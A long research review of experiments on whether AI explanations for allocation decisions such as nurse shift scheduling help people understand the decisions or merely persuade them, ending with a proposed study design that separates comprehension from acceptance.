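The reasons may also have made checking quicker. A manager who reads "reduction of overstaffing" can go straight to the top row of the plan, which shows how many nurses each shift has. Without a reason, the manager first has to find out what is wrong with the shift. Participants still looked at the plan for about 17 seconds per suggestion, so they hadn't stopped checking.

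Both interpretations fit the gaze data. Researchers could distinguish between them by having the program give a false reason, such as "reduction of overstaffing" for a shift that was already short of nurses. People who wanted only reassurance would tend to accept the suggestion, while people who used the reason to guide a check would tend to catch the mistake.

### How the decision looks to the person on the plan

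A ward manager who accepts one of these suggestions usually changes someone else's shifts. The study's acceptance figures therefore mostly measure how often people approve changes for others. The four nurses were judging a plan for an invented ward.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *What to expect from opening up 'black boxes'?*, Schlicker, Langer and colleagues (2021) asked 209 healthcare professionals to imagine that either a person or an automated system had refused their vacation request. Participants read either no explanation, one based on equality (everyone gets the same), or one based on equity (people get what their contribution deserves).

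Participants thought a human decision-maker treated them with more respect and gave them more of a say, but they thought the automated system was more consistent. Leaving out the explanation made them feel less fairly informed only when a person had made the decision. Perhaps people expect reasons from a manager but not from software. If so, a hospital can't assume that its scheduling program explains enough just because nobody complains.

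The participants then took the manager's role and could hand the decision to an automated system. Those who handed over an unpleasant decision often shifted responsibility to the system, and they responded differently when the person affected asked for a reason. On a ward, a nurse with a complaint will usually take it to the manager, who may be less able to answer if the system made the choice.

The kind of reason given for a decision also affects how fair people think it is. Uhde, Schlicker and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness and Decision-making in Collaborative Shift Scheduling Systems*, had 51 healthcare workers judge 18 short conflicts in which they and a co-worker wanted the same day off. Each conflict ended with a decision and a one-sentence reason. Participants rated the fairness of the result and the process from 1 to 7. Decisions in favour of the greater need, such as a doctor's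 appointment, averaged 5.06, those that evened out free time averaged 4.57, and those that rewarded effort averaged 4.11. Winning or losing the day off made no significant difference to the ratings.

A reason like "reduction of overstaffing" isn't based on any of these principles. It may satisfy a manager responsible for staffing levels but seem irrelevant to a nurse with a doctor's appointment. To give reasons based on need, a program would need information about the appointment, but one nurse whom Uhde and colleagues interviewed didn't want to tell everybody why she wanted to swap a shift.

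In the same experiment, conflicts that the two workers settled together scored 4.84 for fairness, compared with 4.33 for conflicts that the system settled, although both came with a reason. The paper reports this difference as significant, but its published test statistic gives a p-value of about .07 on a two-sided test.

A later experiment gives better evidence for the same pattern. In *Experiential Benefits of Interactive Conflict Negotiation Practices in Computer-Supported Shift Planning*, Uhde, Laschke and Hassenzahl (2022) had 94 healthcare workers imagine four conflicts over time off. For one group, the system settled every conflict. The other group could first try to resolve each conflict with colleagues, and the system decided only if they failed. The scenarios didn't say who got the time off. Participants who could negotiate rated the process fairer (4.92 vs. 4.07 on a seven-point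 scale, p < .01).

Real negotiation can reveal facts that no program has, such as that a friend could just as well meet on Thursday or that a colleague wouldn't mind arriving late at a party. Zahedi and colleagues simulate the bargaining, so their method can't reveal such facts.

But when the conflict was almost impossible to resolve, the two groups gave nearly the same fairness ratings, 4.49 with negotiation and 4.44 without. Mira's Saturday is a conflict of that kind. If no solution spares both people, negotiating may add little to how fair the process seems. The reason for the decision may matter more, but the experiment didn't vary the reasons.

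Rollwagen and colleagues cite 2025 focus groups by Renggli and colleagues, in which 21 nurses and supervisors discussed automatic scheduling. Most saw a chance of more efficient and fairer schedules, but 38% worried about the AI's reliability and the loss of human oversight.

### Six months of explained schedules for 156 nurses

All of these studies used imaginary shifts. *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* (Shia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) instead reports on a system that made actual schedules for 156 nurses in eight departments of a Taiwanese hospital. It compares six months of manual scheduling in early 2023 with six months of AI-assisted scheduling later that year.

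One part of the system predicted how much work each nurse could take on from factors such as fatigue, experience and recent overtime. Another part then assigned the shifts, balancing workload, preferences, staffing needs and other goals across all the nurses. Each nurse could see an explanation made with SHAP, which divides a model's prediction into the contributions of its inputs.

The researchers used SHAP to explain the workload prediction, not how the system chose between nurses. To protect privacy, each explanation also used only the reader's own data. A nurse could therefore learn that she had recently worked little overtime, but not that a colleague had asked for the same day off or was more tired. This is roughly the opposite of a contrastive explanation, because it doesn't tell her why the system didn't choose Jonas instead.

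Nurses' average satisfaction rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale, and their rating of the system's transparency rose from 2.6 to 4.3. All eight managers and 21 of the 24 nurses interviewed said transparency helped resolve conflicts. "When someone questions an assignment, I can show them the SHAP explanation," said one manager, who also reported fewer complaints about unfair schedules.

These were real shifts, so the nurses had good reason to care about the answers. But they got the explanations and better schedules at the same time. The share of preferences met rose from 72.4% to 88.1%, and workloads became more even. Those improvements alone could have made the nurses happier, and the study had no group that got the new schedules without explanations.

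Shia and colleagues also found that nurses who looked at the explanations more often were more satisfied (r = 0.456). They acknowledge that the causation could be reversed, since satisfied nurses may be more willing to explore the software.

In a survey, 122 of the 156 nurses said the explanations helped them understand their shifts, but only 82 looked at them regularly (at least once per scheduling cycle). So at least 40 nurses found the explanations helpful without reading them regularly. Some may have needed to look only once, or a manager may have shown them an explanation when they complained. Others may have been expressing general approval of the new system. The researchers recorded how often nurses viewed the explanations but didn't test whether nurses interpreted them correctly, which they name as a limitation.

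The study's strongest claim about fairness, that the system completely removed a bias against less experienced nurses, needs better evidence. In its table, novices have exactly 69 unpopular shifts in each of four categories before the change and exactly 49 in each afterwards. The table also lists only 164 night shifts in the first six months, less than one a night across eight departments that included intensive care, so the published figures can't be a full count of the shifts nurses worked.

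Even with explanations, 11 of the 24 nurses interviewed described some remaining tension when the system overrode a strong personal preference in order to keep the schedule fair.

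## Experiments that vary the length and persuasiveness of explanations

Researchers who vary the length or persuasiveness of an AI's explanations have mostly studied advice and predictions, not allocations. Their participants judge whether an AI is right about a trivia question, a job candidate or a student's grades. None of them loses something, such as a day off, because the AI gave it to someone else.

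Some of the findings may therefore not apply to Mira, who has a motive to look for weak points in an explanation that favours Jonas, her rival claimant. A long text that impresses a neutral reader might seem to her like an excuse. But the experiments have an advantage over most studies of allocation because many of their questions have right answers, so researchers can count how often an explanation persuades people to follow bad advice.

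The allocation studies provide little evidence about the effect of length alone, because Zehtabi and colleagues varied content along with length, and Zahedi and colleagues only simulated longer negotiation trees.

### Route advice in 50 to 1,000 characters

Maehigashi and Yamada (2025), in *Effects of AI Explanation Length on User Trust and Acceptance*, studied how people choose a route with an AI's help. Route choice depends partly on taste, so the AI's recommendation was not simply right or wrong. In the first experiment, participants received either no explanation or a Japanese explanation of 100 or 300 characters. Explanations increased both trust in the AI and acceptance of its recommendations, but the effects of the two lengths did not differ significantly.

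The second experiment added explanations of 50 and 1,000 characters. People accepted more recommendations when the explanations had 300 or 1,000 characters than when they had 50. Acceptance did not differ significantly among 100, 300 and 1,000 characters, and length had no effect on trust ratings.

Maehigashi and Yamada conclude that added length stops helping at about 100 characters, or roughly 50 English words. The exact point is less certain because their published abstract reports that 300 characters did better than 50, but not that 100 did. Acceptance may still have been rising somewhat between 100 and 300. The abstract also gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so small gains beyond that are possible.

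If the threshold did apply to allocations, some contrastive explanations would be too short to meet it. Mira's, which compares 10 hours of work with 6, has only 28 words. But a longer version might just make her more willing to do the count, without helping her understand more.

### Longer answers and misplaced confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024; published in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested whether longer explanations help people judge an AI's answers. In the experiments that varied length, 179 people each saw 40 questions with a language model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Most participants knew little about the subjects, so they had to rely on what the model wrote.

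The answers came in three lengths. The shortest stated an answer and a level of confidence, such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]", without giving a reason. These were the median word counts:

| Model and type of question | Long explanation | Short explanation | No reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 115 | 34 | 9 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 64 | 24 | 9 |
| GPT-4o, short answer | 95 | 24 | 9 |

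People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and most confident in answers with long explanations. The evidence for both increases was strong, with Bayes factors (which compare how well the data fit a difference and no difference) of over 100 for the first and 25 for the second.

The longer explanations did not make people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this as the probability that a person would rate a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The average was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers without an explanation. The data supported no difference about four times as strongly as a difference.

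Steyvers and colleagues suspect that people judged the explanations by surface features such as length. That is plausible, but the long explanations also contained more reasons, and readers who lacked the background to check those reasons may still have tried to weigh them. The reasons weren't always good. One short explanation reached the right answer to a physics question from the false premise that velocity is conserved in collisions.

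Short statements of uncertainty helped people judge the model's answers more than long explanations did. The researchers also varied whether the model wrote that it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and people's confidence changed accordingly. When they looked only at answers whose wording matched the model's internal estimate of how likely it was to be right, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones than they had been with the models' ordinary explanations.

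### Hidden, brief and extensive reasoning

A person who receives an explanation may know something the AI doesn't, as Mira would if she had watched Jonas get faster at counting stock. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) tested how seeing an AI's reasoning affects people's use of such knowledge.

In the experiment, 752 people played hiring managers. They studied ten past decisions, then judged 40 candidates and earned a small bonus for each correct decision. For each candidate, they first decided alone, then saw the AI's recommendation and made a final decision.

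For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI both had ratings of education and experience. For the other 20, participants also had a rating of personality fit, which they knew the AI didn't have. This rating carried the most weight in the formula that determined the correct decisions. Chen and colleagues designed the task so that the AI would do better than people with the same information, but worse than people who also had the personality rating.

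One group saw only the AI's recommendations. A second also saw a brief explanation with one line of reasoning, and a third saw an extensive explanation with three lines of reasoning. In the published example, the brief version has about 60 words and the extensive one about 180.

| | Hidden | Brief | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that agreed with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
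| Final decisions that agreed with the AI, person knew more | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Rise in accuracy once the person knew more | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

At the stage when people knew more than the AI, and so had the best grounds to disagree with it, seeing its reasoning raised their agreement with it by about 4 percentage points (p < 0.001 for each length). Tripling the length of the reasoning made almost no further difference.

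Chen and colleagues conclude that visible reasoning crowds out people's own knowledge, based partly on smaller rises in accuracy among people who saw the AI's reasoning. These figures probably exaggerate the harm. When people had the same information as the AI, those who saw its reasoning agreed with it more often and were therefore slightly more accurate. Because they started from a higher level, their later rise would be smaller even if both groups ended up equally accurate.

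The researchers also had a language model shorten the AI's original reasoning before displaying it, and for the extensive version they asked for three reasons "that support the final decision". This would tend to remove doubts and false starts, the parts most likely to make a reader disagree. The experiment is therefore better evidence about one-sided explanations than about raw AI reasoning.

### Persuasive wording

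In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues varied the style of explanations while keeping their average lengths fairly similar. Each of the 320 participants made 20 predictions with help from GPT-4o. Half predicted whether students would pass a class, and the other half predicted whether people earned more than a certain income.

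A quarter of the participants saw only the AI's prediction. The others also saw an explanation in a neutral style, a persuasive style, or what the researchers' prompt called a "propaganda and logical fallacies style". All three versions used the same facts. For one student, the neutral explanation noted that two absences suggested regular attendance. The propaganda version added that any doubt would be "a baseless attack on this student's evident potential".

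Marusich and colleagues found that people followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone (p = 0.03). The persuasive style came close to a significant effect (p < 0.09), but the extreme style did not, perhaps because the exaggeration made people suspicious. These results did not match the researchers' prediction that people would follow the AI more often as the wording became more persuasive.

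Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups (p = 0.44). An exploratory analysis suggested that this was because explanations made people follow both right and wrong predictions more often, with at least as large an increase for the wrong ones.

Suppose the AI gets 14 of 20 predictions right. If an explanation persuades someone to follow one more right prediction and one more wrong one, their score stays the same. The share of right predictions they follow rises by about 7 percentage points (1 in 14), and the share of wrong ones by about 17 (1 in 6). If both shares had risen by 5 points, accuracy would have improved by about 2 points, which this experiment could easily have missed. So the explanations may have affected accuracy, but people gained much less than they would have if the explanations had helped them recognise good advice.

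Other results also suggested that persuasive wording didn't help. People took longest to decide after reading the extreme explanations. About 23% of those who read either persuasive style made more accurate predictions than the AI, compared with about 31% of those who read neutral explanations or none, though this difference wasn't significant. All participants learned after every choice whether they had been right, so they could notice the AI's mistakes, unlike someone who gets a single explanation of a shift plan.

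Friendliness didn't make an AI more persuasive either in an experiment reported in *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026). In the scenario, experts advise a fictional city to set aside a budget for the risks of a new flood barrier. This resembles an allocation decision because it would leave less money for other public services. The 407 participants, who had no personal stake in the decision, approved or rejected the budget and then talked to an AI assistant that argued against the experts.

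The assistant gave all participants the same arguments. It used a neutral style with some and added greetings, praise and emojis for others. For half of each group, it also explained the arguments with analogies from the participant's job, studies or hobbies.

The neutral assistant without analogies lowered people's confidence in the experts the most. Warmth alone and personal analogies alone each reduced this effect by about 7 points on a 100-point scale. An assistant with both was about as persuasive as one with neither. Yazan and colleagues suggest that references to someone's background may fit a warm assistant but seem odd from a neutral one.

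Despite these differences in confidence, people's decisions didn't detectably differ between the styles. Among those who had first approved the budget, between 54% and 60% rejected it after the conversation, depending on the style. The experiment had no group that reconsidered without talking to the assistant, so some of these people might have changed their minds anyway. But only 9.5% of those who had first rejected the budget went on to approve it, which suggests that the arguments had an effect.

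### The same facts as text, charts or colours

An explanation's format can also affect how persuasive it is. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, so that struggling students could get extra support. They made an initial prediction, saw the AI's suggestion, and then made a final prediction. The analysis covers 283 participants, who each judged 15 cases.

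Some people saw only the AI's suggestion. The others also saw how much each fact about the student had counted towards it, shown as a bar chart, as text, or as coloured highlights in the table of facts. The researchers intended all three formats to give the same information.

When the AI disagreed with their first choice, people switched to its suggestion 43% of the time. The odds of switching were 6.5 times as high for people who read a text explanation, and 4.9 times as high for people who saw a chart, as for people who saw no explanation. Highlights had no significant effect.

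The 6.5 in the first result is a ratio of odds, though Spillner and colleagues describe it as people being 6.5 times "as likely" to switch. If 35% of people switch without an explanation, multiplying the odds by 6.5 raises that to 78%, so switching becomes a little over twice as likely. The estimate is also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 22, and it applies to people without experience of AI. For those with experience, the odds were about 1.8 times as high.

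The text persuaded inexperienced people almost as well when the AI was wrong:

| Readers of the text explanation | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI experience | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| With AI experience | 51.1% | 36.9% |

Neither group came close to appropriate reliance. The experienced readers rejected more of the bad suggestions, but they also rejected about half of the good ones.

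The comparison between formats has a serious weakness because the groups differed in more than the format of their explanations. People who saw highlights or no explanation took part in an earlier round, in which the researchers had chosen the AI's suggestions in advance. The text and chart groups took part later and saw suggestions from a working model, though the researchers made the two systems about equally accurate. The analysis was also exploratory, meaning Spillner and colleagues looked for patterns after collecting the data instead of testing a prediction.

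The researchers changed their plans because many participants had barely read the explanations. In the later round, one explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of participants didn't follow it. The AI agreed with everyone's first choice in that case, so participants had little reason to read on. Across the study, people took about twice as long to make their second choice when the AI disagreed with them.

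This makes it more likely that someone in Mira's position would read an explanation carefully, since she already disagrees with the decision.

### Arguments for an answer, or for and against it

Kambhampati, who worked on the negotiation-tree method, also co-wrote *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026). The experiment had five groups of 25 people, all high-school graduates. Each person read an AI's answers to eight difficult questions in mathematics, physics or chemistry and judged whether each answer was correct. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

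| What people saw with the question | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Answer and arguments for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |
| Answer and a summary of the AI's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Answer and the AI's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |

The table supports only part of what Palod and colleagues conclude. They say that only the two-sided explanation really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, while one-sided arguments and the AI's reasoning made people accept more answers, right or wrong. But people who saw the full reasoning accepted far more right answers than those who saw only the answer, and no more wrong ones. Their overall accuracy was 60.4%, the same as with the two-sided explanation and higher than the 53.8% for people who saw only the answer.

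The group given the two-sided explanation accepted wrong answers least often, at a rate 7 points below the answer-only group's. But each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so a gap of that size could easily arise by chance. Giving both sides is promising but needs a larger test.

The ratings of helpfulness give a clearer warning about self-reported understanding. Participants rated whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. The one-sided arguments did best, with 83% of responses calling them helpful, although a different model had written them afterwards to defend the answer. Only 56.5% called the full reasoning helpful, even though the AI had produced it while working on the question. (The paper cautions that such reasoning may not accurately reflect how the AI arrived at its answer, either.)

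People accepted 87% of the answers when they called the full reasoning helpful and 36% when they called it unhelpful, but they judged more answers correctly when they called it unhelpful (67%, compared with 56%). They rated the reasoning after deciding whether the answer was right, so some may have called it helpful because they already believed the answer. Either way, feeling that they understood was a poor sign that they had judged the answer well.

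### Three reasons a longer text might persuade

A longer explanation might persuade people because it contains more reasons, takes longer to read, or seems to have taken more effort. More reasons would give Mira more to check, but if reading time or apparent effort persuades people, an employer could get the same effect with padding.

Most experiments on length can't distinguish between these accounts, because a longer explanation usually changes all three at once. The experiments by Steyvers and colleagues have this problem, and the route-choice experiments by Maehigashi and Yamada apparently do too.

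The best evidence that padding can work comes from Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*. They took ten paper reviews written for a machine-learning conference and lengthened each one without adding substance, for example by repeating the summary in other sections and copying in the paper's abstract. This raised the average length from 268 words to 755.

The researchers then randomly assigned 458 experienced reviewers to rate either an original review or a padded one. Padding raised the average rating of overall quality by 0.56 points on a seven-point scale (p < 0.0001). The padding added no reasons, so the number of reasons can't explain this result.

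The largest effect on any criterion was a rise of 0.83 points, on a five-point scale, in ratings of whether a review "covers all the required aspects". This fits the idea that the padded reviews looked more thorough. But they also took longer to read, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of apparent diligence from that of reading time. It also measured how good people thought a review was, not whether they agreed with it.

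In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) varied waiting time instead of text. They had 240 people use an AI assistant for tasks such as writing a slogan or advising a colleague. The assistant waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds before it began to answer, and the text then appeared at the same speed for everyone.

People who waited 2 seconds for an answer rated it as less thoughtful and less useful than people who waited 9 or 20 seconds. Many participants took a delay as a sign that the AI was deliberating. The longer waits didn't add reasons or reading time, so this result is good evidence that apparent effort can improve people's opinion of an answer. It is not direct evidence about persuasion, because participants weren't deciding whether to accept a recommendation. The delay didn't affect how often they sent prompts or copied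 the assistant's text.

The table sets these two experiments beside three others that help to separate the accounts:

| Comparison | More reasons? | Longer to read? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues: three lines of reasoning or one | Yes | Yes | No more agreement |
| Goldberg and colleagues: padded reviews or originals | No | Yes | Higher quality ratings |
| Tan and colleagues: a wait of 9 or 20 seconds, or of 2 | No | No | Higher ratings for thoughtfulness and usefulness |
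| Spillner and colleagues: text or highlights | No | Yes | Apparently more switching |
| Yazan and colleagues: personal analogies or none, in a neutral tone | No | Slightly | Less persuasion |

In the hiring experiment, two more lines of reasoning added reasons, reading time and an appearance of effort but did not raise agreement, which counts against the simplest version of all three accounts. One line may have been enough to make the AI seem competent. That would fit the route-choice finding, where added length also seemed to stop helping after a certain point.

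The hiring experiment also controlled for waiting time. Participants who didn't see the AI's reasoning saw a message that the AI was thinking, displayed for as long as the brief explanation took to appear. The brief explanation still led to more agreement once participants knew more than the AI, so the delay alone can't explain the effect. Either the reason persuaded people, or visible reasoning made the AI look more diligent than a loading message did.

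Reading time has the least support as an independent cause. In the study of student dropouts, people spent about four times as long on their second choice with a text explanation as with none, and they switched more often. But once the analysis controlled for the explanation's format, people who took longer weren't significantly more likely to switch. This is only weak evidence against reading time as a cause, because people chose how long to spend and may have spent longer on cases they found difficult.

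In the flood-barrier experiment, extra words may also have weakened the message. The personal analogies made each answer about 21 words longer without adding any arguments, and Yazan and colleagues suggest that they may have diluted the existing ones. The separate effects of warmth and analogies were no longer significant when the analysis accounted for the answers' length and readability. But the style of an answer partly determined its length and readability, so the analysis can't show whether style, length or readability weakened the message.

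Apparent diligence therefore best explains the higher ratings in the peer-review and waiting-time experiments, but none of the experiments isolates its effect on whether people accept a decision. It can also put people off, as some people who waited a long time for the AI assistant became frustrated or began to doubt its reliability.

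## How to design a study that separates understanding from persuasion

Each of the main allocation studies has some of the features needed to tell understanding from persuasion, but none has them all.

| Study | Participants | Stakes | Comparison | Comprehension test | Behaviour recorded | Wrong allocations shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zahedi and colleagues, tasks | 38 and 40 students | Imagined | Bare assertion and full costs (38 students only) | On the scenario only (38 students) | None after the explanation | No |
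| Zehtabi and colleagues, several domains | 207 and 40 students or graduates | Imagined | Apology, or counterfactual explanation | On the scenario only | None | No, only unfavourable ones |
| Lee and colleagues, snacks | 71 people in 23 groups | Real snacks | None | None | Groups could change the result | No |
| Zar and colleagues, rides | 430 online workers | Imagined | All facts, or a random selection | Attention check only | None | No |
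| Suryanarayana and colleagues, votes | 465 online workers | Bonus | Crowd's reasons, or none | Practice quiz only | None | No rule to judge by |
| Lavender and colleagues, tasks | Online workers | Real tasks | No explanation | Understandability rating | Task performance | Agent began without knowing people's abilities |
| Rollwagen and colleagues, shifts | 16 hospital staff | Invented ward | No reasons | On forecasts, not reasons | Accepting advice, eye movements | Not sorted into good and bad |
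| Shia and colleagues, shifts | 156 nurses | Real shifts | None | None | Viewing of explanations | Not sorted into good and bad |

### A real loss and the participant's own foil

Suppose researchers hire people online to do short office jobs. A program divides five jobs among each participant and four fictional teammates, one job each, and the participant learns that the program is designed to minimize the total minutes. The participant gets the stock count, which is 20 minutes of counting items in photographs of shelves. This happens in each of ten rounds, but the teammates' times differ from round to round. At the end, the software draws one round at random, and the participant has to do the job they ended up with in that round.

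In a footnote to the early version of their paper, Zahedi and colleagues note that students "were not really asked to do the tasks". They treat the students' ability to follow the scenarios anyway as proof that the results generalise. That ability suggests the scenarios were clear, but students who didn't have to do the tasks had little reason to look for flaws in an explanation.

Before seeing any explanation, participants arrange the five jobs as they would have liked. This arrangement is their foil. Anyone who leaves the program's allocation unchanged in the first round has no objection to it and can finish there.

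Results are harder to analyse when participants choose their own foil than when they are given a ready-made one. One person may ask for a swap that delays the team by a minute, and another for a swap that delays it by half an hour. The software should record each delay so that the researchers can check whether the groups faced similar ones.

Participants should also pass a quiz on the rules before the researchers assign them to groups. Silva, Schrum and colleagues did this in an experiment on AI advice, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), and removed anyone who missed any of five questions. Zehtabi and colleagues instead asked their check question after the explanation and discarded the scenarios in which people got it wrong. If one explanation leaves more people confused or bored than another, discarding their wrong answers afterwards makes the groups less comparable.

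The tutorial shouldn't reveal what the explanations look like. Rollwagen and colleagues put placeholders in their tutorial video wherever the versions differed.

### Varying content and length separately

The study needs three main groups. One gets no explanation, one gets a placebo explanation, and one gets a contrastive explanation. Suppose a participant wants to swap the count for the report, which Jonas has. The times are Mira's and Jonas's from the shop, with five minutes for every hour:

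| | Stock count | Report |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | 20 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Jonas | 35 minutes | 10 minutes |

These two jobs take 30 minutes under the program's allocation and would take 50 after the swap. Half of each explanation group gets a text of 17 words:

- **Contrastive:** "Your swap would take the team 20 minutes longer, because Jonas needs 35 minutes for the count."
- **Placebo:** "You have the count because the program chose this allocation after considering everyone who was available today."

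The other half gets the same text followed by 38 words of padding: "The program used the list of jobs that the team had to finish. It also used the list of people on the team. It then produced an allocation, which you can see at the top of the screen."

Padding makes an explanation longer without adding a reason, so if people accept more allocations when the explanation is padded, the added length persuaded them. A table of all 25 times would also make the explanation longer, but it would add facts, so researchers testing such a table should compare it with a padded text of the same length.

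Varying length in this way needs no extra people. With 64 people in each explanation group, the researchers can compare the 64 who read a contrastive explanation with the 64 who read a placebo. Half of each group reads a short text and half reads a long one, so the researchers can also compare 64 people who read a short text with 64 who read a long one. The study would be less able to detect whether padding helps one kind of explanation more than the other.

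### Testing comprehension with a new foil

To test comprehension, the software describes a new foil and asks whether the program would prefer it. A good question is one that people with a plausible misunderstanding will get wrong. For example, someone who reads that Jonas is slow at counting might think the program always gives the count to the fastest counter. This question would reveal the mistake:

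"Tomorrow you have the count and Rosa has the filing. You need 20 minutes for the count and 15 for the filing. Rosa needs 25 minutes for the count and 30 for the filing. Would it be better, by the program's criteria, for you to swap?"

The answer is yes. Rosa counts more slowly, but the swap would cut the total from 50 minutes to 40.

Six questions of this kind would give a score from 0 to 6, and guessing would give 3 on average. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025), a study of explanations for recommendations made to groups, also used six questions. Its participants rated their own understanding before and after the test, and the main analysis used only the later ratings. The earlier ratings are closer to what ordinary users would report, since ordinary users don't take a test that might show them what they have missed.

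The experiment by Silva and colleagues is further evidence that ratings can't replace the test. 286 people answered multiple-choice questions about everyday situations with advice from a virtual agent. Seven groups saw different types of explanation, and an eighth saw none. Everyone then rated 30 statements about how clear and usable the explanations were. The total score correlated at 0.56 with trust in the agent, but only at 0.15 with the number of correct answers. Counterfactual explanations scored significantly higher than no explanation, yet the groups didn't differ significantly in accuracy or in how often they took the agent's advice.

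The group without explanations rated the same statements, including "The explanations were useful". Their total averaged 158 out of 210, higher than the 145 from people who had seen a probability for each answer. So the questionnaire must partly measure something other than the explanations, perhaps how much people liked the agent.

Shymanski and colleagues did not ask their no-explanation group about explanations it had not seen, but this left the ratings without a baseline. A comprehension test provides a baseline because every group can take it.

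### Making acceptance a choice with a cost

In each round, the participant either accepts the allocation or pays a fee to appeal. If they appeal, the software uses everyone's current times to compare the allocation with the participant's foil, the alternative in which they get the job they asked for. If the foil takes fewer minutes, the participant gets that job. Otherwise they keep the job they were allocated and lose the fee. The job and any fee apply only in the round that the software draws at the end.

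The size of the fee determines how well appeals measure understanding. Suppose a successful appeal earns $2 and an appeal would succeed in three rounds out of ten. Someone who appeals every round without checking gains an average of 60 cents per round before the fee. With a 10-cent fee, they still make money, so an appeal is weak evidence of what a participant understood. With an 80-cent fee, they lose money on average, but someone who has found a mistake still gains $1.20 by appealing. People value their time differently, so the researchers would need to test the fee on a small group first.

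A participant might think the job should rotate but accept the count because the appeal covers only minutes. The software should therefore also prompt participants to say whether they agree with the allocation and why.

All groups need the same right to appeal, because *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision Making* found that the chance to contest a decision can itself make the procedure seem fairer. It also found no evidence that human oversight affected perceived fairness, so it is more reasonable to let software decide the appeals.

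### Why some allocations must be bad

If every allocation in a study is good, a persuasive explanation and an informative one can produce the same result. These invented figures show how bad allocations separate them:

| | Good allocations accepted | Bad allocations accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| Explanation A | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| Explanation B | 80% | 30% | 50 points |

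Explanation A raises acceptance of good and bad allocations by the same 20 points, so it persuades people without helping them tell the two apart. Explanation B leads to appropriate reliance much more often, because people accept most good allocations and reject most bad ones. In a study that tested only good allocations, A and B would look equally successful.

Researchers should report both rates, because overall accuracy can hide the problem. If half the allocations are bad, people make the right choice 55% of the time both with explanation A and with no explanation. If only 30% are bad, accuracy is 65% with A and 57% with no explanation, but only because accepting more allocations leads to more right choices when most of them are good. In the experiment by Silva and colleagues, the agent was right on nine of the 14 main questions, and they note that people who trusted it could be expected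 to score above average.

The explanations of bad allocations must also be as fluent as the others, or people could reject them for clumsy wording. The simplest way to ensure this is to use the same text for both. The program in this study works from last week's times, and participants can open a log of current ones. The explanation gives Jonas 35 minutes for the count in both rounds. In a good round, the log also lists 35 minutes. In a bad round, it lists only 10, so the swap would take 25 minutes instead of the current 30.

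The software can create the log after the participant names a foil, so it can make almost any sensible foil right or wrong as needed. Each explanation accurately describes the program's calculation, but in a bad round that calculation uses an outdated number.

Including a round with incorrect explanations lets researchers test whether people notice when they understand less than they think. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* found that participants' ratings of their own understanding tracked their ability to predict the AI's decisions only when the explanations were fully correct and the participants predicted accurately. A study with only correct explanations could therefore make self-ratings look more reliable than they are.

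This design covers only allocations that are bad by the program's own standard. It can't score someone who rejects that standard, because there is no agreed right answer to whether saving minutes matters more than taking turns.

### Making the explanation worth checking

People may accept a bad allocation because they don't bother to check the explanation. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that this is partly a strategic choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. They call accepting a wrong AI answer overreliance and rejecting a right one underreliance.

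Across five experiments, 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was wrong about 20% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall, so a careful participant could find the mistake.

Highlighted routes reduced overreliance in the hardest mazes but not in the easy or medium ones. The easy mazes were simple enough to solve without help, so the highlights saved little effort. Written directions, such as "left, up, right", didn't reduce overreliance even in the hardest mazes, because they took so much work to follow. When the researchers coloured the route blue after it crossed a wall, average overreliance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw this version.

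An allocation study should therefore use a problem that is hard to solve but has an explanation that is easy to check. If Mira and Jonas must each take one of two jobs, there are only two possible allocations, so an explanation saves hardly any work. Five jobs and five people give 120 possible allocations and 25 person-job times to compare. The contrastive explanation points to one number that the participant can look up in the log, while the placebo leaves them to search for the mistake themselves. Checking every step of a long negotiation tree could take as much effort as solving the problem, so the tree might work more like the written directions.

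In another of the experiments, Vasconcelos and colleagues varied the bonus for a correct answer, and people relied less on wrong suggestions when it was 50 cents than when it was 1 cent. In *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, Vasconcelos describes such bonuses as a stand-in for other benefits. A free Saturday would be such a benefit for Mira, so the finding is another reason to give participants a real loss.

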